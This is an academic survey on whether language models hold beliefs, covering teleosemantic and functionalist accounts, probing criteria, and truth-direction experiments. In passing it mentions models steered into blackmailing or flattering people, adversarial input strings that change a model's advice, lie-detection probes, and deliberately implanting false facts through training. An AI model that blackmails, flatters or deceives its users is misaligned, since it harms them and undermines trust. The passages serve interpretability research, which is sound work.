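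If the bridge closed only this morning, training can't have selected a state for representing that closure. The second half of Millikan's definition covers such cases. If training shaped a mechanism for keeping track of what messages report, the states that mechanism produces derive their functions from it, even when the report is new. Roloff argues in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that every theory of selected functions needs derived functions of this sort, which also cover traits that first appear during an individual's lifetime.

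Nobody can observe the ancestors of today's beavers, but developers who have kept the training data and saved copies of the weights during training can check which texts strengthened a state. Suppose they find that the "open" state developed because it helped with affirmative statements, while another part of the network handled "not open". The state's lack of effect on negated sentences would then not be a malfunction, because handling negation was never its function. But this wouldn't support calling the state a belief, because it could do everything training selected it to do and still do much less than a belief does.

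*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a related objection to using teleosemantics to explain how representation first arises. Teleosemantics determines what states are about in a system that already uses them in an organized way. Selection involves no representation, but saying that later parts of the system use a state correctly already assumes the organization that needs explaining. For the bridge model, this would mean that training history can help settle what the "open" state represents, but not whether the later layers treat it as a representation.

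### Text, raters and bridges

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) applies Shea's account to the two phases of training. In pretraining, the weights change according to how probable each word is after the preceding ones. A false continuation that people often write gets no penalty for being false. In later training, people reject some answers because they are false, so falsehood partly shapes the network.

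Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that, for a while, most people don't hear about it. A network that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write.

The same could happen with the bridge. Suppose it closes on Monday, but for a week the local paper and everyone in town keep writing that it's open. A model with only pretraining succeeds when it completes "The quickest way to the hospital is" with "over the bridge". An assistant trained to be accurate fails when it says the same thing, although their internal states may be very similar.

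*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) disputes the second verdict. It argues that features in a pretrained model represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, not towards the world. If the raters lived in the town, they would have approved of the bridge answer all week. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that later training can connect a model's states with the world, because the raters apply a standard of factual accuracy. They add that people rely on others in much the same way. Most of us can think about enriched uranium without ever having been near it.

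The frog example from biology raises a similar problem. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, but Shea holds that its task is to catch flies or food, because catching those kept the habit going. By the same reasoning, the raters' beliefs could correspond to the small dark shapes and the bridge to the food. But a frog that swallows a pellet gets no food from it, whereas a model that repeats its raters' mistakes still gets the full reward. The sceptics therefore seem to have the better case when raters rely on what they already think. Their case is weaker when raters look up the answer, and it would fail if training scored the model by whether drivers reached the hospital.

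Raters can also reward a state for a reason unrelated to bridges. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu that like the sight of red and climb a hill each morning to find it. This happens to keep them away from predators in the valley, which is the only reason the trait spread. On Millikan's theory, the state that red causes in them represents the absence of predators, but Pietroski thinks it obviously represents red. Now suppose raters prefer short answers, and the bridge route takes fewer words to describe. The "open" state might survive training because it shortens answers. It would then be hard to justify, on a theory based on selection, the claim that the state represents an open bridge, even if it responded only to open bridges.

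In 2024, the philosopher Grindrod objected that fine-tuning is a fairly marginal procedure, so it would be odd if it made the difference between states that are about the world and states that aren't. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that fine-tuning only has to change the standard by which a model's outputs succeed or fail, not explain why the model is impressive. The reply is consistent, but functionalists may not like its implication that a little extra training could change what a state is about while leaving nearly all its causes and effects unchanged.

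Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, thinks the debate wrongly starts by asking how words become connected to things. A cat that tracks a mouse is closely connected to it without any language. The bridge model has no such contact with the bridge, because its information about the bridge comes only from text.

### Can a predictor have the function of tracking truth?

In a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a basic language model has no real knowledge, since at bottom it only predicts sequences. In terms of functions, the argument might go like this:

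1. Pretraining selects states only for helping to predict the next token.
2. A state has only the functions that training selected it for.
3. So no state in a pretrained network has the function of tracking truth.

Herrmann and Levinstein's reply, that a system may track truth as a means to some other goal, applies to the step from 1 and 2 to 3. For a parallel in biology, suppose a change in the blood of some antelopes let them take up more oxygen and so graze higher up, where better pasture helped them survive and breed. Selection favoured the change for all of these effects, so taking up oxygen is one of its functions, even though only breeding spreads the trait. Similarly, tracking the bridge could be a state's function if that was how the state improved prediction.

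Coelho Mollo and Millière explain why a network trained on text might keep track of facts about the world. A closed bridge, for example, leaves traces in many kinds of text, such as council notices, complaints about traffic and apologies for late school buses. A network could learn each pattern separately, or it could keep track of whether the bridge is open or closed, which explains them all. Keeping track of the bridge needs far less of the network's capacity, because the bridge has only two states and there are thousands of ways to write about them.

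Coelho Mollo and Millière's best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained only to predict moves in recorded games of Othello. It developed directions in its activations that encode which squares are "mine", "yours" or empty. When researchers used one of these directions to flip a piece in the model's encoding of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that games are a special case, with fixed rules and a small set of objects, and claim only that pretraining might work this way in limited areas.

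Williams describes two ways a network might predict capitals in ordinary text. It might start from a country's true capital and then adjust its answer to suit a writer who is bad at geography, or it might rely directly on which city names tend to appear with which countries. Researchers could test this by shifting the activations to match either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and seeing which change improves prediction more. The real capitals and the word patterns differ in cases such as Australia, which writers may mention more often with Sydney than with its capital, Canberra.

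None of the work in Williams's survey included this comparison. Chen and colleagues came closest in 2023, when they pushed activations away from a city's real coordinates and found that two models got worse at naming its country. But they scored the answers for truth, although both models had been trained only to predict text, and they didn't test whether word patterns could explain the result instead. So the reply to Shanahan shows that a predictor could have the function of tracking truth, but leaves open whether any large pretrained model does.

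The answer may also be something in between. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a network's states may represent features of the world that don't match human concepts. The "open" state might track something like "people who ask about this route get across without complaining", which usually goes with an open bridge.

### What the designers intended

The builders of the bridge model presumably meant it to give drivers accurate directions, so we could call conditions normal when people use it as its builders intended. We usually think about artefacts this way. For example, a trackpad's function is to move the cursor because its designers meant it to do that. Shea accepts design as a source of functions, and *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* appeals to designers' intentions to explain how a language model's outputs can have meaning and be true or false.

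Defining normal conditions by designers' intentions would be circular as a general theory of the mind, because intentions are mental states. This is less of a problem for networks, whose designers already have minds. The greater difficulty is that the designers had intentions about the model's advice but none about the direction inside the model, which they didn't know would exist. We can use their intentions to judge that sending a driver to a closed bridge is a failure, but not to identify which internal state failed.

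### Five hard cases

In the first four of these cases, the "open" reading is high but the model doesn't recommend the bridge.

- *Altered input*: someone adds a string of odd characters, found by computer search, that makes the model recommend the ring road.
- *Role play*: a user asks the model to play a ferryman who tells everyone to take the boat.
- *Fine-tuned copy*: in a copy that writes thrillers, the state affects chase scenes but no longer affects route advice.
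- *Damage*: a storage fault has wiped the weights that connected the state to routes.
- *Chance copy*: a random number generator happens to produce exactly the bridge model's weights, and the result gives the same advice as the original.

In the table, "excused" means that the failure doesn't count against the belief, either because conditions are abnormal or because the network is malfunctioning.

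| | Pretraining data | Later training | Conditions of use | Designers' intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered input | Excused, since such strings are very rare | Excused, unless training included attacks | Excused while attacks are rare | Excused, unless they meant the model to resist attacks |
| Role play | Counts, since fiction is common | Counts if raters rewarded role play | Counts if role play is common | Counts if they planned for role play |
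| Fine-tuned copy | Excused, as failure at an old function | Counts, since the state has a new function | Counts, since the advice rarely follows | Counts, if they meant the copy only for thrillers |
| Damage | Excused | Excused | Depends on whether we include undamaged copies | Excused |
| Chance copy | No normal conditions | No normal conditions | Same as the original, once people use it the same way | No normal conditions |

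Role play gives the strangest result. Like the novel in which a character has to cross the river, role play seems a poor reason to deny that the model has the belief. But speaking as a character is as normal as anything else for a network that learned from novels and scripts. Anyone who takes normal conditions from the pretraining data should therefore probably rewrite law 3 to cover what a speaker in the text believes. The law would then no longer be about the model's own beliefs.

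The normal conditions for the fine-tuned copy depend on how recent the relevant history should be. Penguins' flippers descend from wings but no longer have the function of flight, so some biologically minded philosophers count only recent selection. That approach favours the later training, but it doesn't specify how much training in thriller writing the copy needs before it loses the old function, and a developer could stop the training at any point.

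The chance copy is a version of Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact double of a person that comes into existence by accident. Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss a "Swamp LLM" and conclude that its states represent nothing, because no history makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. Millikan takes the same view of accidental doubles, and compares crediting them with functions to mistaking fool's gold for gold. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses Swampman to ask whether an AI system's states need the right origin to represent anything, or whether learning, design and their role in the system could be enough.

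Under a Ramsey–Lewis definition without a historical condition, a chance copy of a trained network believes whatever the original believes, because its states have the same causes and effects. Every probe and every intervention would also give the same result on both networks. Bence Nanay's theory defines a trait's function by what the trait would contribute to fitness, not by its past, so it could support the same conclusion if a network can have something like an organism's fitness.

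Coelho Mollo and Millière also consider a less extreme accident, in which a network that has only been pretrained happens to have exactly the weights of a finished assistant. On their view, this network has only the representations that pretraining can provide, so the states that get their content from later training in the assistant represent nothing in the pretrained network. Even a brief period of fine-tuning would start to give those states content, although both models would already have given a driver the same directions to the hospital.

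## When an internal feature counts as a belief

When a probe can predict from a model's activations whether a bridge is open, researchers might claim that the activations carry information about the bridge, that the information is in a form later layers could use, or that later layers do use it. Even proof that later layers use the information would not settle whether the model believes that the bridge is open.

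### Information, usability and use

In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the ways neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers talk about representation into three levels, which roughly correspond to these claims. They don't think the higher levels are better, since different research projects need different concepts.

At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about. A common measure is *mutual information*,

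*I*(X, Y) = *H*(X) − *H*(X|Y),

where *H*(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and *H*(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. If the bridge is open on half of all days, *H*(X) is 1 bit. If a probe's reading is right 90 per cent of the time, whether the bridge is open or closed, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the reading carries about 0.53 bits.

The requirement that a feature carry information about something is easy to satisfy. By the same standard, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The requirement is even easier to satisfy for truth. The sentence "Canberra is the capital of Australia" is true whenever it appears in a dataset, so its words alone determine whether it is true, and the input tokens carry as much information about its truth as any later activation. Each layer computes its activations from those of the previous layer, so the activations,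 taken together, can lose information about the text but can't gain any.

If a probe for truth works at layer 20 but not at layer 2, the layers in between have rearranged the information so that a simple probe can read it. Baker and colleagues give the retina as an example. Its signals contain enough information to identify the object a person is looking at, but a linear decoder couldn't identify the object until the brain had processed those signals much further. At Level 2, a state's information must be relevant to the system's goals, in a usable format, or both. Whether a format is usable depends on the user, just as an encrypted file is readable only to someone with the key. A researcher who fits a linear probe assumes that the network's later layers can read roughly what a linear probe can.

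Level 3 requires the system to use the information it carries. Many parts of a monkey's visual system carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but on this view only those that affect the monkey's judgement represent the direction. A system can also misuse information that is intact. People who put on glasses that shift the image reach to one side of an object, although their visual system still has all the information needed to locate it.

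A model uses a state in this sense only if the state's causal effect fits what it supposedly represents. If pushing activations towards "open" made the bridge model produce gibberish, the direction would affect the output, but in a way unrelated to the bridge being open.

Baker and colleagues asked visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference to place themselves on this scale. Some said they think about representation at Level 3 but publish at Level 2, and nobody reported the reverse. The sample was small and informal, but the answers fit the way people often talk about probes. They say "the model represents *p*", which suggests that the model uses the information, when their evidence is about whether a probe can decode it.

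### Whether a representation must be able to be wrong

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns information and use into criteria for networks, and adds a third. Harding divides a network at some activation. The upstream part turns an input *s* into the activation *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns *h*(*s*) into an output. The task D is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property Z if

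- they carry information about Z (*information*),
- the network uses this information to perform D (*use*), and
- it is possible, at least in principle, for *h*(*s*) to misrepresent Z for some input in D (*misrepresentation*).

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory of representation, not necessary and sufficient conditions. Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one of Harding's imaginary examples, a language model wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model represented "waltzes" as a verb. That explanation makes sense only if the model has a state that can misrepresent a word's part of speech.

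Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, spells out the information and use conditions in more detail but drops misrepresentation. On this account, a system's state represents a feature if the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism that produces that behaviour. A map of Toronto meets these conditions for someone who navigates by it, but not for someone who only uses it to soak up spilled milk.

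Yetman has three arguments against the misrepresentation criterion.

1. An accurate map can lead to failure. A driver who always holds it upside down relative to the compass will get lost reliably.
2. An inaccurate map can lead to success. If it shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do fine.
3. Knowledge is a representational state, and nobody can know something false. If representations had to be capable of error, knowledge wouldn't be one.

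The two maps show that errors in a representation don't correspond exactly to errors in behaviour. This weakens Harding's reason for the criterion but doesn't show that the criterion is wrong, because both maps could misrepresent the city, and one of them does. As for knowledge, a woman who knows that the bridge is open could have been in the same state of mind if it had closed an hour ago. She would still have represented it as open, but she wouldn't have known that it was open.

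Harding could respond that the highway map represents the roads only for the task of highway driving. Yetman objects that having a map of Toronto should help to explain how someone gets from any point in the city to any other, not just how they perform on one task. This criticism matters more for belief than the one about error, because the bridge model's state became a plausible candidate for a belief partly through effects the researchers hadn't planned for, on departure times and cyclists' routes.

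### From representation to belief

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) uses the examples of a dictionary and animal tracks in the snow to show that we can learn about the world from things that carry information about it but know nothing. Unlike the tracks, a network uses some of the information in its states, but Baker and colleagues accept that a system could have representations at all three levels and still have no beliefs.

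A representation may stand for a concept without expressing a proposition. In 2024, researchers analysed Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few units from a set of up to 34 million. One unit responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. This is good evidence that the unit carries information about the bridge and that the model uses it. But as Chalmers points out, methods like this are better at finding concepts than propositions, and this unit doesn't represent the bridge as being open, closed or red.

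Finding several concepts at once does not help either, unless something in the network binds "open" to "bridge" and "closed" to "ring road". Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe for names, another for countries and a third to detect which name and country belong together. They could then read off propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". The third probe uses a part of the activation space where a name and a country have matching values if the network has bound them together.

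To count as a belief, a feature must do more than represent a proposition, because a system can also want or suppose what it represents. Chalmers proposes as a long-term goal a *thought log*, a running record of everything a system believes, wants and supposes. An entry for a chess program might list the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. Probes for propositions would at best supply the credence in such an entry, and it isn't obvious how to extend them to the goals. On Chalmers's view, an attitude plausibly counts as belief in part because it combines with desire to produce action in the usual way.

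Hofweber and colleagues think that belief also has its own standard of correctness, which is truth. If a man falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is incorrect even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing wouldn't be incorrect just because it's false.

They use this standard to argue that a network with only pretraining has no beliefs, even if it represents the world. Its states are supposed to help it predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, the states that make up this picture would be doing what they should. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could change this. So could a camera that keeps the model's states responsive to its surroundings, or training text that someone selected because it was true, rather than text that merely happened to be true.

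This argument may also imply that human beliefs don't have truth as their standard, because natural selection didn't reward our ancestors for truth as such either. Yet we still call a false belief mistaken even when it is useful. It isn't clear why a predictor's states couldn't have truth as their standard in the same way. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know precisely what gives a state this standard.

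### Four criteria for belief-like states

Herrmann and Levinstein propose a more practical test. They want a state that plays something like the role of belief in a language model and also helps people understand the model. Their test has four criteria, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* means that what researchers decode from the state is mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Credences are measured with a scoring rule under which forecasters expect the best score when they report their actual credences. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why language models perform so well. A state fails if its reading is no better than chance on questions such as whether Paris is in France. Accuracy alone can't identify beliefs, because a usable test needs uncontroversial sentences, and on those, truth coincides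 with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners.

A state has *coherence* if its readings are consistent with one another, don't change when someone rephrases a sentence, and extend to logical combinations. If the reading is high for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should be high for the two joined by "and". If a model seemed to accept that the cup is to the right of the dog but reject that the dog is to the left of the cup, the state would lack coherence, and Herrmann and Levinstein wouldn't know what the model really believed. Theories of rational belief require coherence too, and researchers can test it without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model's credences that it is even and that it is odd should add up to one.

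Hofweber and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious why a network should be coherent. People learn from a world that contains no contradictions, whereas a language model learns from text that is full of them. They conclude that no norm of coherence applies to a model with only pretraining. Herrmann and Levinstein can still use coherence as a criterion, since they could say that an incoherent predictor is less belief-like.

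*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. A direction fails if it separates true from false sentences about numbers but not about cities, or if it points towards truth in geography and towards falsehood in medicine. With a uniform state, researchers could develop the method on capital cities and arithmetic, then use it to read off what a model takes to be true about, say, job candidates.

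*Use* requires the model to tend to use the state as a belief when it works out what to write. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a person who doesn't want to get wet can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, it should recommend something like the newspaper instead. A state fails if pushing it has no effect or the wrong kind of effect. True beliefs should generally make a model better at whatever it is doing, even if it is trying to deceive someone, but this is hard to check when nobody knows what it is doing.

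In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria and found high accuracy in large models, reliable effects from steering, moderate coherence, and uniformity for probes trained on varied data.

### A thermometer, an idle direction and a misled model

Three cases show what each criterion contributes. The first is a wall thermometer. The second is a direction in the bridge model from which a probe can read whether a sentence is true, on every subject and even when the sentence is negated, but which no later layer uses. The third is a model whose developers rewrote its training text so that everything it learned about world geography is false but internally consistent, and which gives advice based on what it learned.

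| | Thermometer | Idle direction | Misled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | High | High | Low |
| Coherence | Almost none, since it can't combine claims | High | High |
| Uniformity | None, since it covers one subject | High | High |
| Use | None inside the thermometer | None | High |

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) mentions thermometers as a standard example of something that carries information, and argues that if representing the world is just a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from doing it. By that standard, thermometers represent the world too. Connecting a thermometer to a boiler makes a thermostat, which uses the information to control the heating. The thermostat can also be wrong, because a candle next to the sensor will turn off the heating in a cold room. It therefore meets all three of Harding's criteria for the task of keeping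 the room warm. But it lacks most of what coherence requires. It has no state for "either it's cold or the sensor is faulty", so it can't rule out one and infer the other. Coherence seems the right place to draw the line between a thermostat and a believer, if there is one.

The idle direction does well on three of the four criteria, but a dictionary of true sentences would do about as well. On a functional definition, the direction does not count as a belief because it has none of a belief's effects. Researchers need to be careful about calling a direction idle, though. People have countless beliefs that never affect what they do but would if someone asked, such as that a cousin's front door is green. Baker and colleagues describe a person who has memorized a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it, and who can use it only after learning more of the language. Similarly, a direction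 that had no effect on 500 prompts about routes might have one on prompts about boats. It is idle in the relevant sense only if it would have no effect on any prompt.

The misled model fails the accuracy criterion, but it seems to believe many false things about geography. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that developers, who control what a model reads, could trick it into terrible beliefs, much as Descartes imagined a demon deceiving him. A criterion of *reasonableness* would require only that the model's conclusions fit its evidence, so it would count the misled model as a believer. Herrmann and Levinstein call this position tenable but prefer accuracy, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading most of the good text on the internet. They allow that reasonableness may be the better criterion for a model with specially prepared training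 data.

Bryan Wilder's *Do LLMs Have Beliefs* also compares a model with what a rational agent ought to believe in its circumstances. Wilder argues that attributing beliefs is useless without some such standard, because sufficiently strange beliefs and preferences could explain any behaviour.

Strictly speaking, Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion may not apply to the misled model's geography, because it covers only questions that the model should get right given its training. If the developers had falsified every subject, no such questions would be left, and the model could neither meet nor fail the criterion. Truth as a standard of correctness handles the case better. A false belief fails that standard, which applies to it only because it is a belief. On this view, a believer must have states that are mistaken when they are false, but it need not be mostly right.

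### Degrees without weights

In a Ramsey–Lewis theory of belief, accuracy would be a law about what a state responds to, coherence a law about its relations to other states, and use a law about its effects. Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria differ from such laws in how they treat exceptions. The conversation with the driver of the heavy truck defeated the strict definition, but under their approach it would at most slightly lower the state's score for use, and nobody would have to find a completer or show that something interfered.

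The criteria of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use come with no rule for combining their scores. Suppose, optimistically, that researchers could measure each criterion on a scale from 0 to 1. State A scores 0.95 for accuracy, 0.5 for coherence, and 0.9 for both uniformity and use, while state B scores 0.8 on everything. A is slightly more belief-like if we average the scores (0.81 against 0.80), but B is much more belief-like if we use the lowest score (0.8 against 0.5). Mendozza and Søgaard's results roughly resemble A's scores, so how much they support belief depends partly on which rule we choose.

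The test cases suggest that the criteria shouldn't all be treated alike. Averaging the scores would make the idle direction fairly belief-like, even though it does nothing. Multiplying them would give that direction an overall score of zero, because its score for use is zero, but it would also mean that a model that was wrong about everything had no beliefs. A functionalist should probably require a belief to have some use in the model, but not require it to be accurate.

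Choosing test questions also involves choosing normal conditions, because whoever compiles the questions decides what the model ought to know and which subjects uniformity should cover.

### What belongs to belief and what helps the interpreter

Herrmann and Levinstein admit that two of their criteria depend heavily on the needs of the people interpreting the network. They call uniformity a "pragmatic" requirement, and say that what counts as high uniformity depends on the methods available. Suppose a network's truth direction is reversed for medicine, so that a single linear probe fails. If someone then builds a decoder that identifies the subject and flips the direction where necessary, the network's representation of truth becomes uniform, although nothing in the network has changed. It would be odd if building a decoder gave the network beliefs it didn't have before.

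They reply that they never set out to define belief in general. They accept that a network that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in *some* sense, since many accounts of belief don't require internal representations. It just wouldn't have a single belief-like representation that anyone could find and work with. This is a convincing defence of the criteria as a research tool, but it means that a low score for uniformity isn't evidence that a model has no beliefs.

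Baker and colleagues point out that the user of a representation can be a scientist, the whole system, or another part of the system. If the user is another part of the system, some of the uniformity requirement may still belong in the definition of belief. To plan a trip, the bridge model has to combine what it takes to be true about the bridge with what it takes to be true about the patient's appointment, which is much easier if its later layers can read both in the same way. Researchers could therefore test whether the later layers treat the state alike across subjects, and the result wouldn't depend on how good the available probes are.

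Herrmann and Levinstein defend accuracy differently. They see no point in calling a model's representations beliefs if the model represented truth badly and its errors made no difference to its performance. They also treat accuracy as a starting point. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers begins with obvious matters, such as whether it's raining, and assumes the speakers are mostly right about them. Similarly, once researchers have a decoder that works on easy questions, they can use it to find where a model is wrong.

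This supports using accuracy as evidence, because a decoder with true readings is more likely to have found beliefs, but it doesn't show that a belief must be true. A better candidate for a requirement is that a belief can be true or false. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to internal representations of emotion. It finds the strongest support for use, since changing these representations changes how often a model blackmails or flatters people, but no direct analogue of accuracy. A state can therefore guide behaviour without having anything to be accurate about, and such a state isn't a belief.

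The criteria may also leave out something that belongs to belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, object that mere *acceptance* could meet all four. To accept a proposition is to treat it as settled for the purpose of acting, whether or not one believes it. An ambulance dispatcher who thinks the bridge is probably open might plan as if it were closed, because someone could die if the dispatcher is wrong. The same dispatcher would plan to use the bridge for a pizza delivery. On the usual view, beliefs respond to evidence and stay the same when only the stakes change.

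Friedman and Duede doubt that current probes can detect this difference. Detecting it would require varying the evidence and the stakes separately and tracking the state through both. Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence criterion wouldn't detect it, because it covers only what a model believes at one time, not how its beliefs should change. For the bridge model, the test would be whether the "open" reading drops when the user mentions a flood upstream but stays the same when the passenger turns out to be having a heart attack.

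## Experiments on truth directions and implanted facts

Most of the evidence about belief-like states in language models comes from experiments that look for a truth direction and test how well it generalizes. More recently, researchers have also trained models on falsehoods to see how far the models come to treat them as true. When either kind of test fails, the model may lack the belief, the probe may have missed it, or conditions may not have been normal. Determining which explanation is right usually takes further evidence.

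### Early probes and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on a model's activations to output the probability that a sentence is true. They applied it to sentences they supplied and to sentences the model generated.

Their method needs sentences that someone has already labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had avoided labels by relying on coherence. They turned each question into a pair of opposite statements and looked for a direction whose readings for the pair, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, made this quantity as small as possible:

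(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two readings add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that gives 0.5 for every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when the prompt led the models to give wrong answers. But a direction for "what most people would say" could do nearly as well, because that is also a property a statement can have when its opposite lacks it.

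In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods on Meta's LLaMA 30b and found that they failed in very basic ways. For example, probes trained on sentences without "not" failed to separate true from false in the negated versions of those sentences. The probes met the accuracy criterion on plain sentences, but their readings weren't coherent.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found truth directions in larger models with a simpler method, subtracting the average activation for false sentences from the average for true ones. When they shifted the activations for a false sentence along such a direction, the model became more likely to label the sentence true. Shifting the activations for a true sentence the opposite way made the model more likely to label it false. So the model used the direction, at least when labelling sentences.

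*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks whether Marks and Tegmark's probes could have been responding to wording alone by comparing them with a classifier that uses only short runs of words and has no access to a model. When trained on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller and tested on sentences about what Spanish words mean in English, the probes were right 97 per cent of the time and the wording classifier 49 per cent, so wording can't explain the probes' success on this test. Wording may explain why a probe failed on another test, with only "larger than" sentences for training and "smaller than" sentences for testing. The wording classifier was wrong every time, presumably because the number words that make one kind of sentence true make the other kind false. The probe on a model with 13 billion parameters was right 7 per cent of the time, so it had probably picked up much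 the same clue. The probe on a model with 70 billion parameters was right 55 per cent of the time.

### Where in the network to look

Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed in *Truth is universal* that models encode truth along two directions, which would explain the failure on negated sentences. Their classifier, which uses both directions, distinguished simple true statements from simple false ones with 94 per cent accuracy.

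The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let τ be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let σ be 1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Suppose the activation goes a distance τ*g* along one direction, which marks truth in general, and τσ*q* along a second direction perpendicular to it, which swaps sides when the sentence contains "not". A probe built by subtracting averages from sentences without "not" weights the two directions by *g* and *q*, so its reading is, up to scale,

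τ(*g*² + σ*q*²).

The reading always has the right sign for statements without "not". For statements with "not", the reading is τ(*g*² − *q*²), which has the right sign if *g* is larger than *q* and the wrong sign if *q* is larger. If they are equal, the reading is zero and therefore useless.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three situations at different layers of one model, the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, the swapping direction accounted for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and the general direction for about 0.1. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 0.33. By the middle layers, the general direction accounted for more than the swapping direction.

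Their probes behaved as the formula predicts. The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true sentence gets a higher reading than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false sentence gets a higher reading than every true one. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" was nearly perfect on similar sentences. On negated sentences it scored close to 0 between layers 4 and 10, then did well in the middle layers, although its training data had no sentences containing "not".

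In this model, the negation failure counts against probes that read too early a layer, not against the belief, because later layers compute something that handles both kinds of sentence. The same could be true of the bridge model. If researchers pushed it towards "open" at a layer where the swapping direction dominates and saw no effect on "the bridge is not open", they would learn little about what the model believes until they repeated the push at a later layer. Poulis and colleagues can't settle this for their model, since they read activations but didn't study what the model wrote.

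*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and proposed a related explanation, that whether a probe still works on negated statements depends more on the model than on the probe. According to Poulis and colleagues, the study's probes worked well under simple logical changes but less well on general-knowledge questions.

### Counting and being asked

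Poulis and colleagues also tested harder sentences. Each sentence in one set began "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" and listed five cities. A probe trained on these sentences scored 0.82. A probe trained on a two-city version, which a model can check without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version. Its score began to drop with lists of three cities.

The score of 0.82 isn't necessarily a failure. A person who has just read such a sentence neither believes nor disbelieves it until they have counted, and a model that has read it once and written nothing may be in the same position. But the fall to 0.57 is a failure of uniformity, because some of the information is present and a direction that works on easier sentences doesn't detect it. Researchers could learn more by asking the model for an answer immediately and again after it has written out the count. If the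 model answers correctly at once, the probe missed something, but if it does so only after counting, there was probably no belief to find.

Asking about a sentence also changed the result. When the prompt began "Is the following correct?", the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the one found when the model just read the sentence. Yet being asked whether Paris is in France doesn't change whether someone believes it. The second direction may represent being about to answer "yes". Some evidence against this comes from another prompt, which asked whether the model was *able* to evaluate the sentence. The literal answer is always yes, but the prompt gave much the same direction, though the model may well have treated it as a question about whether the sentence was true. A cleaner test would ask whether the sentence is *incorrect*, so that the right answer for true sentences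 is "no".

### Typos and translations

In the experiments so far, researchers trained a probe on one kind of sentence and tested it on another, so any failure could have come from the probe. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) removed much of this doubt by training new probes on each altered set of sentences. They tested ten models on four datasets, altering the sentences by adding typos, stray punctuation or "not", putting them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translating them into French and Spanish.

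They measured how unfamiliar a sentence is to a model by its perplexity. For tokens *u*₁ … *u_N*, this is

exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*u_i* | the tokens before it)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

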